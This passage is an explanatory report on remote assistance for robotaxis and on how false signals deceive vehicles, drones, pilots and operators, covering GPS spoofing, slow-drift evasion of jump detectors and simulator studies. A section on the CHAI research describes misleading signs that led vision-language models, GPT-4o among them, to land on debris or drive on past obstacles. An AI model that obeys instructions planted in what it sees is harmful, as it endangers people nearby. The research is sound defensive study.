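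When Waymo's software meets an ambiguous situation, the car sends a request to an agent who is free and certified for that kind of question. The agent might check whether the car is empty, say whether a road is closed or suggest a path around an obstacle, and then waits for a request from another car. Waymo told Markey in a letter that the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds". The car keeps driving itself in the meantime, and the software resolves most of these situations before the agent answers.

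This arrangement spares the agent long periods of watching for rare faults and gives her a steady series of short tasks instead. But she has a few seconds to understand each situation, and she hasn't seen what led up to it.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or at most 43 cars per agent if all 70 share the work. Not all of those cars were driving at once. The fleet covered over four million miles a week, or about 38,000 kilometres an hour. If the cars averaged 30 km/h, about 1,300 were on the road at a typical moment, or 18 per agent.

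The 70 also include the Event Response Team, senior staff who handle collisions and talk to the police, so fewer than 70 people may be available for ordinary questions. The ratio may also have changed since then. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports that Waymo's weekly rides grew from more than 400,000 in February to more than half a million by November.

Whether 43 cars per agent is a lot depends partly on how often the cars ask for help, which the companies won't disclose. Suppose, for illustration, that every car asks once an hour and each request takes an agent 30 seconds. A car then needs nobody for the other 3,570 seconds of the hour, and the formula gives a fan-out of 3,570 / 30 + 1 = 120. The whole fleet would keep 3,000 / 120 = 25 agents busy, so 70 would be ample.

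Sharing requests among the agents matters as much as the number of agents. If each agent handled only her own 43 cars, she would be busy a little more than a third of the time, and roughly one request in three would wait for her to finish another. When 70 agents share the requests and an average of 25 are busy, a request almost never waits, if requests arrive independently.

### When many cars ask at once

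If the cars request help three times as often, the fan-out falls to 40. The fleet then needs 75 agents but has only 70. Those 70 can answer 8,400 requests an hour, but 9,000 arrive, so the queue grows by 600 an hour. After the first hour, a new request waits more than four minutes, and the wait keeps growing until requests slow down or more agents log in.

| Requests per car per hour | Cars one agent could handle | Agents needed for 3,000 cars |
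|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 40 | 75 |

A sudden event that causes the same problem for many cars is harder for a company to plan for than a busy Friday night. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. They attribute this to the lack of traffic lights, which could stop a car even if a remote agent were available immediately. But a power failure might also create a queue for agents. If 500 cars in a blacked-out city each needed help at a dark junction every two minutes, and each request took 30 seconds, those requests alone would occupy 125 agents.

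Such a surge overwhelms the pool, because pooling works only when few cars need help at once. Cars that run the same software and drive in the same city will often have trouble with the same things. So even if companies published their average rate of requests, it would be a poor guide to the rate in the worst hour of the year.

The companies describe some ways of handling a surge. Waymo moves work to another centre if one fails. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its agents are and can bring in more of them, pass requests between centres or take robotaxis out of service. Taking cars out of service is the surest of these measures, but it doesn't help a car that has already stopped in the middle of a junction. Motional, another robotaxi developer, can send staff by road when an agent can't resolve a problem remotely, but they could take a long time to arrive in a city full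 of stationary cars.

### How much does delay matter?

A remote agent sees the road slightly late, and her answer takes a little time to reach the car, a delay engineers call latency. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compares the latency figures that the companies supplied. The table adds details from their letters. The delays are one-way.

| Company | Delay in milliseconds | Can staff drive the vehicle remotely? | Usual shift |
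|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No | 12 hours |
| May Mobility | 100–140, at worst 500 | No | 7¾ hours |
| Motional | 300 to the agent, 80 back | No | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 | No | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph | 7½ hours of active work |
| Waymo | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad | No | About 9 hours |
| Zoox | At worst 333 | No | Not given |

These figures are not strictly comparable, partly because Markey's office groups Waymo's medians with other companies' averages. A median also does not show how slow the slowest connections are, and those are the ones that matter for safety.

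Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines. Markey's office considers this an unnecessary risk, partly because of the longer delay. Waymo replied that the network matters more than physical distance, and that its two American centres have the same delay although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. By its own figures, however, the delay from abroad is 100 milliseconds longer.

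For remote assistance, that difference is small. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in 100 milliseconds. If the agent takes three seconds to look at the picture and answer, the car travels 42 metres. Most of the delay is the agent's thinking time, wherever she sits, and the car must be able to stay safe without help for that long. Waymo says it doesn't design these requests to help avoid collisions.

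Remote driving is different because every correction to the steering or braking arrives late. Markey's office cites a 2019 study by Neumeier and colleagues suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No comparable threshold exists for remote assistance.

Tesla is the only company of the seven that allows remote driving on the road. Its staff may take control only after other measures have failed and the car is moving at no more than 2 mph. The car then limits them to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed it covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to hit a person standing close to the bumper. Tesla says its software checks connection quality before it accepts any command. The company gave Markey no figure for delay, although delay matters more for remote driving than for anything the other six companies do.

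Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. An agent can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, to get it out of a fast lane. Waymo said in February that nobody had used the tool outside training.

### How often do people step in?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. Aurora said the frequency varies. May Mobility said its figures were confidential and could mislead, because companies count differently. Nuro argued that disclosing details of its operations could create security risks. Tesla did not answer the question and referred to trade secrets. Zoox pointed to the crash reports it files with regulators.

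Motional disclosed a little more, although it gave no rate. It said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6 per cent now. This suggests that its cars have become better at getting round obstacles such as parked lorries, but the falling share doesn't prove that people intervene less often, because requests about other things may have increased.

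Waymo gave the fullest argument for keeping the number of help requests secret. It said that requests per mile had fallen substantially and that the raw number was "not material" to judging the software, since cars often request help as a precaution and then resolve the situation themselves. The objection has some merit. A public ranking by number of requests would favor a car that never requests help, even when it needs it, over a safer car that makes ten requests as a precaution and needs no help.

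But that is a reason to publish better numbers, such as how often an answer changed what the car did, how long cars waited at the busiest times and how often agents were wrong. Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. For oversight, a more practical reason to want the figures is that fan-out depends on how often vehicles need a person and for how long. Without both numbers, nobody outside a company can tell whether 70 agents are too few or far more than enough.

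Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Nusca that people accept technology more readily when they understand its limitations. He thinks companies could earn more trust by being open about those limitations, including the role of remote staff.

The companies were more willing to describe how they look after their staff. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts and can report fatigue without penalty. May Mobility requires a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. Waymo's agents can log out when they are tired, and the system gives their tasks to someone else. Waymo also retrains all its agents every six months and immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake. These rules deal with tiredness and carelessness, but an alert, well-trained agent can still misread a scene she has only just been shown.

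### The school bus in Austin

On 12 January 2026, just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended its two stop arms, the hinged signs that signal other traffic to wait. An empty Waymo was approaching from the opposite direction on an undivided road. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based partly on video, describes what happened next.

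The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

The Waymo correctly stopped for the bus, then passed it illegally because of the remote assistance it had asked for. Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the Waymo did no worse than they did, but a system that has already stopped for a bus should do better than drivers who ignored it.

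The NTSB has not established why the agent gave that answer. Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture. Waymo does not require American licences from its staff abroad, but this agent was in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against overseas staff. A slow connection is possible, but Waymo's median delay from its American centres is 150 milliseconds, much less time than a bus takes to load children.

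The wording of the question may have contributed, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and a "No" could answer either. An agent with seconds to answer and no memory of the scene might also take the passing traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading. Both explanations are guesses until the investigation ends. The investigation opened in January 2026 and could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

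### Can a vehicle reject bad advice?

The companies assured Markey that a wrong answer from an agent could not make their vehicles do anything dangerous, because the software checks every suggestion. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Waymo wrote that its software can reject suggestions and that the company tests this ability with every new release. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances.

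The companies' examples concern paths. When an agent suggests a route around an obstacle, the car can check with its own sensors whether the route is clear. Waymo links to a video in which a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it, and Motional says its car will not proceed if an object is in the way. There is no reason to doubt that this works in many cases, so an agent who draws a path through a cyclist probably can't cause a collision.

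In Austin, the agent told the car that the signals were not active, rather than giving it a path to follow. The road past the bus was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. To reject the answer, the software would have needed good evidence of its own that the signals were active, but it had asked because its evidence was inconclusive. Software is less able to detect bad advice in the uncertain situations where it most needs help.

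The assurance is therefore plausible for suggestions that would lead into an obstacle, but weak for answers about what a signal or sign means. One case is enough to refute the strong claim that the software will catch any dangerous answer, but not to estimate how often such errors get through. The companies don't publish how many suggestions their vehicles reject.

A better safeguard would account for the consequences of each mistake. If the agent wrongly says that the signals are active, the car waits behind a bus for a minute, but if she wrongly says that they are not, it may hit a child. A company could accept a single "yes" but require a second agent to confirm a "no", or keep the car stationary until the bus moves. Requiring a second agent would add to the workload, and the invented fleet above would have one available on an ordinary day but not during a surge.

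### Problems that a car does not report

Since the Austin case, regulators have focused on the driving software. Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to stop them from passing school buses, and said it had finished updating them by mid-November. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the update had worked. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

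NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents, so it isn't clear how many, if any, besides the one on 12 January began with a wrong answer from an agent. The cause matters because a software update can enable a car to recognise a stop arm, but it won't help if the car still sends the question to an agent who answers it wrongly.

Remote staff can help after something has gone wrong. When a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near a school in Santa Monica, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. The agent could not have prevented the collision, because it happened far too quickly for the car to send a request and receive an answer.

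A larger gap in this kind of oversight is that cars can misjudge a situation without detecting any difficulty. On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Three had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar failures.

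If a car's software mistakes a closed lane for an open one, the mistake will not trigger a request for help, and if nobody is watching the car, nobody will notice until it is among the workers. Hiring more agents to answer requests would not solve this. The company would have to pay people to watch cars that appear to be driving normally, which would bring back the vigilance problem and greatly reduce the number of cars each person could oversee.

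## How do false signals reach the operator?

A robotaxi that drives into a closed construction lane has usually misread the road on its own. Someone could also cause the same mistake on purpose, and a remote agent might not notice the difference at first. A software fault tends to recur in much the same way, but a person who wants to mislead a vehicle can find out what its operator checks and target something she doesn't check.

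### What counts as deception

To deceive is to cause a false belief with a signal that somebody made or chose for that purpose. This definition excludes sensor error and honest ambiguity. An example of sensor error is a satellite receiver among tall buildings, which may be wrong by 50 metres because it picks up reflected signals. In honest ambiguity, the sender is sincere but the signal has more than one meaning, as with the remote agent's "No" to Waymo's two-part question about the school bus.

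Jamming removes information without creating a false belief. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the air traffic control association CANSO, describes jamming signals as "not specifically designed to mislead" and notes that aircraft systems generally detect the effects. In November 2026, probable jamming disrupted GPS, the US satellite-navigation system, on about 50 aircraft over the Netherlands for some 20 minutes. Seven crews bound for Schiphol reported the problem and landed safely using other systems, according to IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026). Jamming can still be dangerous. A small aircraft had a fatal crash in New Mexico in May 2026 while the US military was jamming GPS in the area. FlightSafety, a pilot-training company, notes that the preliminary accident report does not establish how far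 the jamming contributed.

Spoofing can occur with or without deception. The FAA's definition, reproduced in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), covers any emission of satellite-like signals that a receiver may track instead of the real ones, whatever the reason for it. The FAA (2016) reported that badly installed devices for rebroadcasting GPS had caused "unintentional spoofing", which set off false ground-proximity warnings in May 2010. Nobody wanted to mislead those crews, so this was spoofing without deception. Near war zones, armies transmit counterfeit signals to misdirect drones and missiles, and passing airliners pick them up too. Although the armies aren't targeting airline pilots, the signals still deceive them because they were designed to produce a false position.

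Under this definition, a signal is deceptive only if someone chose it in order to mislead. If a car misses a stop sign because the paint has worn off, nobody has deceived anyone. If a thief notices that cars miss the worn sign and moves it to a busier junction for that reason, the same sign becomes a deception. A plywood lorry left in a field as a decoy for a surveillance drone is also a deception. The drone's sensors all work perfectly, and its camera records the shape and colour correctly, but the operator wrongly concludes that the lorry is real.

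A display that hides uncertainty is the most difficult of the three. Suppose a drone's software can locate it only to within 80 metres, but the map shows a sharp icon. The operator will probably believe that the drone is exactly there. Leaving out the margin of error to keep the screen tidy is just bad design, but leaving it out to make the drone look more precise than it is deceives the operator. The display is identical in both cases, so an outsider can't tell which happened without knowing the designer's intent. Manufacturers' misleading claims raise the same problem.

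### Five places where a falsehood can enter

In the loop of sensing, estimating, displaying and commanding, a false signal can enter at five places.

| Entry point | What is false | What the operator's screen shows | Evidence of deliberate deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | An object, picture or text near the vehicle | The vehicle's estimate, correctly | Research |
| Sensor | The signal that a sensor receives | The vehicle's estimate, correctly | Research and service |
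| Data link | A message to or from the vehicle | Whatever arrived, correctly | Research; in service, links pass on false positions |
| Display | The picture on the screen | Something other than the vehicle's estimate | Hard to find |
| Alarm | A warning, or silence where there should be one | Possibly a correct map, possibly not | Service, as a result of false sensor signals |

When a false signal enters through the scene, the sensor or the data link, the operator's screen may still be working correctly. It shows an object where the software estimates it to be, and the operator is misled because she takes that estimate as fact.

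A false signal often affects more than the system it first enters. Within seconds, a counterfeit satellite signal can shift the map in a cockpit, set off an alarm there and cause the aircraft to radio a false position to an air traffic controller's screen. Sorting cases by entry point shows where a defence could have stopped them, but it does not identify everyone misled further on, so this also requires following the signal onwards.

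### Believed and true position

In *Drone Hack*, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe how their University of Texas team misled a drone with a counterfeit GPS signal at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. The unmodified drone, about 1.5 metres long, was hovering about 18 metres above the ground when the team transmitted the signal from a hilltop about 620 metres away. The signal made the drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot stood by to keep it from drifting out of control.

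Only an altimeter measured the drone's height directly, and the team had not tampered with it. But the drone's software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, so the false GPS signal still brought it down. A second sensor therefore protects a vehicle only if the software gives it enough weight against the first. The team achieved short-term control in all three dimensions. They concluded that crashing a drone this way is not difficult, but steering it precisely is, because the attacker needs to know its true position at every moment.

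The team ran this test on its own drone at the government's invitation. Iran claimed to have captured an American surveillance drone by similar means in December 2011, but Shepard and colleagues call the claims "highly questionable".

The gap between the believed and the true position follows a simple rule:

error = believed position − true position

As with the power-line drone, the autopilot keeps the estimated position on the route, so the true position is off the route by the size of the error in the estimate.

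Many systems guard against false position signals with a jump detector. Suppose a drone receives one position per second, and its software rejects any position more than 10 metres from where the drone should be, given the last accepted position and its speed. A false signal that moved the estimate 600 metres at once would fail this test. But if the error grows by only one metre per second, each new position is one metre from the prediction, so the software accepts it and uses it to predict the next. The error reaches 60 metres after a minute and 600 metres after ten, without triggering an alarm.

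The remedy is to look at a longer period. Betti Sorbelli, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *UAVs Path Deviation Attacks*, describe a detector that adds up the small disagreements between the satellite receiver and the drone's motion sensors instead of judging each one separately. In the example, the two would disagree by 60 metres after a minute. The survey reports that the method worked in simulated attacks. But motion sensors also drift on their own, so the detector has to tolerate some disagreement, and a slower deception could stay within that tolerance, though it would take longer to do the same harm. Restivo, Dodson and colleagues, in *GPS Spoofing on UAV*, caution that checks using a drone's existing equipment are among the easiest to install and generally also the easiest to get around.

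An operator could also catch the drift by noticing that the icon is on the power line while the camera shows a field. She would have to make that comparison unprompted, and how well people do this has to be tested in experiments.

### How common spoofing has become

Spoofing of aircraft in service was rare a few years ago and is now routine in some parts of the world. Most of the available figures measure slightly different things. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, gives a provisional figure of 57.1 losses of GPS signal per 1,000 flights in 2025, up from 56.1 in 2024 and 28.1 in 2021. These figures don't measure how often crews received a false position.

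IATA (2026) found that reports of spoofing were 193 per cent higher in 2025 than in 2023, while reports of jamming were 67 per cent higher. Some of the increase in spoofing reports may come from crews who have learned to recognise spoofing and now report it.

Reports also miss most cases. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), RNT Foundation's summary of an Aviation Week article. The summary also quotes a belief that the real number is 50 times higher, or about 300,000. SkAI Data Services, a company that tracks interference, estimates that around 900 flights are affected a day, or some 330,000 a year. This similar total gives the higher estimate slight support, but SkAI's figure includes jamming and may cover a wider area.

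Reports of GPS spoofing rise and fall with military activity. Gazeta's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*, a Portuguese version of the BBC's analysis of SkAI data, gives 99 flights reporting spoofing in the Persian Gulf in February 2026 and 5,381 in March, after war with Iran broke out on 28 February. In the Baltic region, cases rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. The worldwide trend is less steady. OBOZ.UA's *Цифрова пастка*, a Ukrainian summary of a Telegraph article, gives 27 spoofed flights on 1 August 2023, 1,394 on the same day in 2024, 806 in 2025 and 1,444 in 2026.

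EASA (2026) listed 43 regions of airspace as the main ones affected by interference in the week to 25 November. One of its tests for possible spoofing flags aircraft whose reported positions imply a physically impossible speed. The test therefore finds crude spoofing that makes the reported position jump, such as the signals that armies aim at drones and that airliners encounter by accident. It would miss a slow drift aimed at one aircraft, so the lack of such cases in the data is poor evidence that they never happen.

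### False positions on other people's screens

Airliners broadcast their position so that air traffic controllers and nearby aircraft can see them. In spring 2026 an aircraft carrying the British defence secretary was flying over Estonia when its broadcast position jumped 300 kilometres to a lake near St Petersburg, where it seemed to be travelling at 11 km/h. A Gazeta reported that more than a hundred passenger aircraft transmitted false positions in the area that day. The Royal Air Force crew continued the flight using an older navigation system, and the British government said the aircraft had been safe.

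The radio link worked as designed and delivered a false estimate to everyone listening. IATA lists false position reports among the possible causes of a mid-air collision. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, says controllers also encounter interference indirectly, when aircraft climb or turn without warning. A controller may therefore have to deal with the effects of a deception that began on an aircraft.

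False signals can also enter through the link between the operator and the drone. Betti Sorbelli and colleagues review several studies in which researchers took control of toy and consumer drones through poorly protected radio connections. The drones obeyed the researchers' commands as if they came from the operator. In such a takeover, the operator would at least see her drone fly off. False messages sent to the operator would be worse for oversight, because her screen could show an orderly flight while the drone was somewhere else.

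Cockpit maps can jump by miles during spoofing, and IATA lists shifted terrain displays among the effects. Spoofing attacks the receiver rather than the display, which correctly draws the false position it is given. Cases of an outsider altering the display itself are hard to find. For now, operators have more reason to worry about what the designer left off the screen than about tampering.

### "Pull up!"

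Some of the most disruptive false signals in service come from the alarm itself. An aircraft's terrain warning system uses satellite positioning to check for high ground ahead. If a counterfeit signal makes the aircraft appear to be near a mountain, the system can issue a pull-up warning while the crew are cruising safely. According to IATA, interference can also prevent the system from giving a warning when it should.

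According to FAA slides from 2024, a pilot who gets a terrain warning during spoofing can either ignore it or follow the checklist and fly the mandatory escape manoeuvre. Pilots learn to trust their instruments and follow standard procedures, so during spoofing they can end up climbing away from terrain that isn't there. EASA wants airlines to report every such "uncoordinated" climb, because it can take the aircraft towards others whose crews do not expect it.

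The warnings may repeat, and according to the slides, crews can't turn down the sound. In *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026), a pilot says that crews sometimes switch off the terrain function altogether. This silences the warnings but also removes the protection against real mountains. In 2024, a GPS spoofing workgroup called the number of false alerts "astounding" and found that the warning system does not work correctly after spoofing, even once the aircraft has GPS again. The workgroup's findings appear in a document from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency.

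The most serious accident in this record had several causes. On 25 December 2024 the crew of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight to Grozny lost GPS and reported "pull up" warnings near the airport, where fog made it hard to land using radio beacons. After two failed attempts they turned back. The aircraft then lost its main control systems and crashed in Kazakhstan, killing at least 38 of the 67 people on board. Vladimir Putin said in October 2025 that Russian air-defence missiles aimed at a Ukrainian drone were responsible. Benoit Figuet, who founded SkAI, told Hunt that interference wasn't the primary cause but had prevented the crew from landing at their destination. The account doesn't separate the effect of the lost signal from that of the false warnings.

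### Signs that mislead cars and drones

An attacker can deceive a machine without radio equipment by altering objects in view of its cameras. Researchers have shown for years that printed stickers can make image-recognition software miss a traffic sign, but they mostly tested academic software. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried the published methods on four car models sold in the United States. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, but certain functions failed every time.

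Part of the explanation is that the cars remember. Once the software has recognised a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until the car has passed it. Suppose that the camera gets ten independent looks at a stop sign, and a sticker hides the sign in 90 per cent of looks. The sticker has to work all ten times:

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So it succeeds on only about a third of approaches. A fake sign needs to fool the software just once. Even if the software accepts it in only 10 per cent of looks, the chance of at least one success is

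1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Memory therefore makes a car less likely to miss a real sign but more likely to accept a fake one. The real difference may be smaller, because successive looks at a sign are not independent. A sticker that fools the car from 40 metres will probably also fool it from 38.

Since then, engineers have begun to experiment with vision-language models as decision-makers for vehicles. These AI systems take in pictures and text and answer in words. Because they can read, they can cope with unusual road signs, but they may also follow written instructions from strangers. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated drone that had to choose between a clear roof and one strewn with debris for an emergency landing. The drone always landed on the clear roof until the researchers put a misleading sign on the other one, after which it went there in 92 per cent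 of runs.

The researchers also photographed the view from a small real robot vehicle while another robot blocked its path, and asked AI models what the vehicle should do. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly decided to proceed in about 4 per cent of cases without a sign and in 88 per cent with a misleading sign on the obstacle. For InternVL, an open-source model, the figures were 17 and 54 per cent. The test measured decisions about photographs rather than collisions, and newer models may do better or worse.

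GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a collision, but recommended driving on because the sign suggested it was safe. An operator reading such an explanation would find the scene described correctly and the sign quoted accurately, so she would have to ask who put the sign there to detect the deception.

Simple attempts sometimes failed. For example, a driving model still stopped for pedestrians when someone held up a plain sign telling it to go. These are all research results, and none documents an attack on a vehicle in service.

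### When doubt is enough

An operator who knows some signals are false will start to discount the true ones. Game theorists analyse this as a signalling game, in which a sender knows something the receiver doesn't. The receiver sees only the signal and must choose what to do, allowing for the chance that the sender is dishonest. In *Strategic Defense Against Deceptive Civilian GPS Spoofing of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Zhang and Zhu apply the idea to a drone's GPS receiver, which tries to infer its true location from a signal that an attacker may have designed. The same reasoning applies when the receiver is a human operator.

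Suppose a drone company gets 20 collision alarms a year, of which 10 are genuine. Landing the drone to check costs 1 unit, and ignoring a genuine alarm costs 20. The operator should respond whenever

share of genuine alarms × 20 > 1

which means whenever more than 5 per cent are genuine. At 50 per cent she responds to all of them, and this costs the company 20 units a year. Now an attacker adds 380 false alarms that she can't distinguish from the others. Only 10 in 400 are genuine, or 2.5 per cent. Responding to every alarm would cost 400 units and ignoring them all costs 200, so she ignores them.

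Her decision is sensible, but the company's costs have still risen from 20 to 200. The attacker has achieved this without steering the drone or making her believe any of the false alarms. By the definition above, each of those alarms is a failed deception. She forms a false belief later, when a genuine alarm sounds and she takes it for another fake.

For terrain warnings, by contrast, a pilot should climb even when only one warning in 5,000 is genuine, if a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless climb. This supports the rule that the manoeuvre is mandatory, at least where a climb does not endanger other aircraft. But pilots don't make this calculation in the seconds after a warning. Ron Hay, who heads the international pilots' federation, told Hunt that false warnings were "becoming normalized" and that he feared crews would lose trust in critical safety systems. The FAA's guide describes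 a similar risk and adds that such trust can be hard to regain. These are expert concerns, and nobody has yet measured how many genuine warnings crews have ignored because of spoofing.

Operators can tell honest signals from false ones if honest senders use a signal that attackers cannot copy. Shepard and colleagues recommended in 2012 that civil satellite signals carry a digital signature that receivers could verify. The operator could then distrust unsigned signals without discounting signed ones.

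Signatures are much less useful on a street. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication requires a known set of trusted senders, but a vehicle in public has to respond to people it has never encountered, such as a road worker holding up a board. Ignoring all written instructions isn't safe either. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), an unprotected driving model turned right because of an advertisement, and the same model drove past a "Road Closed" sign. The researchers' protective software compared the text with the rest of the scene. For example, when a drone was looking for a place to land, the software rejected a misleading message because people were visible on the roof.

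## Can operators tell when a vehicle is being deceived?

Software does not catch every false signal, so the operator often has the last chance to notice one. *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (Gontar, Homans and colleagues, 2018) uses a model of how people detect deception that Grazioli published in 2004 after studying internet users. In this model, a person first notices something that contradicts what she expects, then thinks of possible explanations, tests them and reaches an overall judgement. An operator who doesn't think of deception as a possible explanation won't detect it, however carefully she tests the others.

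A supervisor who sees that a drone's camera picture doesn't match the map may blame the camera and rely on the map, as the attacker intends.

Few experiments have tested whether drone operators can tell when a vehicle is being deceived. Much of the evidence comes from pilots in simulators of crewed aircraft, who have regular practice in handling faults and more instruments to compare than a drone supervisor does.

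### Student pilots and false GPS

In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025), 30 student pilots in Florida flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft. Each flew three short trips during which the displays began to give false readings. No alarm sounded, and the students had no air traffic controller to ask.

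| Flight | What was false | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Naples to Fort Myers | Distance, time and heading, which led towards another airport | The moving map |
| Approach to Tampa in poor visibility | Speed (too high) and heading, which led to the parallel runway | Engine instruments and a separate speed gauge |
| Take-off from Daytona Beach | Speed, which fell to zero | Engine instruments and the view outside |

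The students took 46.7 seconds on average to respond. At the speed planned for the first flight, about 190 km/h, an aircraft covers almost 2.5 kilometres in that time. Beginners averaged 52.3 seconds, students with a private licence 46.9, and those with a commercial licence or an instructor rating 42.0.

Durieux and colleagues appear to have tested this effect of experience incorrectly, by comparing the three average times with the level numbers 1, 2 and 3. That comparison gives exactly the F they report, 221.90. F must exceed a threshold for a result to count as significant, and their threshold of 7.71 is correct for two groups of three numbers each. For 30 pilots in three groups, it should be about 3.35. Such a test shows only that times of 42 to 52 seconds are larger than the numbers 1 to 3. Experienced students may have been faster, but the paper doesn't report how much times varied within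 each level, so the ten-second difference could be chance.

Whatever their speed, the students were poor at working out the cause. On every flight, they all seemed to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed. The more experienced students were more likely to radio for help when unsure, and their flights had significantly different outcomes from beginners' flights. But students at all levels knew little about spoofing.

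Two of the flights are a questionable test of that knowledge. The airspeed indicator in a real Cessna measures air pressure and doesn't use GPS, so a fake GPS signal would not make it drop to zero. Durieux and colleagues counted students as misled if they believed the indicator had failed and followed the wrong procedure. But it was reasonable for students to think the indicator had failed, even if the procedure they followed was wrong.

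The experiment also differed from a real attack in ways that could make deception easier or harder to notice. The simulator could not falsify the moving map, so a student who looked at it on the first flight could see where she really was, a clue that a real attack might not leave. But a real pilot might get an alarm or a call from a controller. The researchers timed the students' gaze with a stopwatch, and a single analyst judged whether each student showed biases such as overconfidence. Nobody had validated those judgements, and Durieux and colleagues present them only as ideas for later research.

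### Airline pilots and a false beacon

Gontar and colleagues tested 22 more highly qualified pilots, with 140 to 23,000 hours of flying experience. They told the pilots the study was about cockpit design. Each pilot flew an approach to Munich by hand and had to turn left 7 kilometres before a radio beacon. For half of them, the needle that points to the beacon swung round about 15 kilometres before the beacon, as if the aircraft had just passed overhead. A pilot who trusted the needle would turn too early, while one who doubted it could check other beacons.

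Each pilot flew the approach once with a warning and once without. In the warning, a controller said the aircraft "could be under a cyber-attack" and allowed no questions. The warning was a false alarm for pilots whose beacon worked normally. The table gives workload on the unweighted NASA-TLX and the number of pilots who turned at the right point.

| Situation | Workload out of 100 | Turned correctly |
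|---|---|---|
| No attack, no warning | 24 | 11 of 11 |
| No attack, false warning | 37 | 8 of 11 |
| Attack, no warning | 49 | 4 of 10 |
| Attack, warning | 42 | 7 of 10 |

Without a warning, the attack doubled the pilots' workload and reduced their average trust in the aircraft's systems from 5.5 to just under 4 out of 7. It also reduced the share of attention they gave to the instruments that show speed, height and attitude, from 60 per cent on a normal approach to 35 per cent. A false warning reduced that share to 39 per cent. An attacker who falsifies one needle can therefore weaken pilots' monitoring of instruments that still work.

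The researchers set the difficulty so that about half the pilots would fail, which means the six failures in ten don't show how often airline pilots would fall for such an attack. The attacked pilots averaged about 6,000 flying hours, against 950 for the others, so lack of experience can't easily explain why they did worse. According to Gontar and colleagues, the pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when they tried to make sense of the needle.

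### False alarms that pilots switch off

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, recruited 30 pilots with experience of the Airbus A320 or a larger related model. The pilots knew the study concerned cyber-attacks but not which systems the researchers would attack. On three successive flights they faced a false terrain alarm, warnings about aircraft that did not exist, and a false glideslope, the radio beam that guides aircraft down to the runway.

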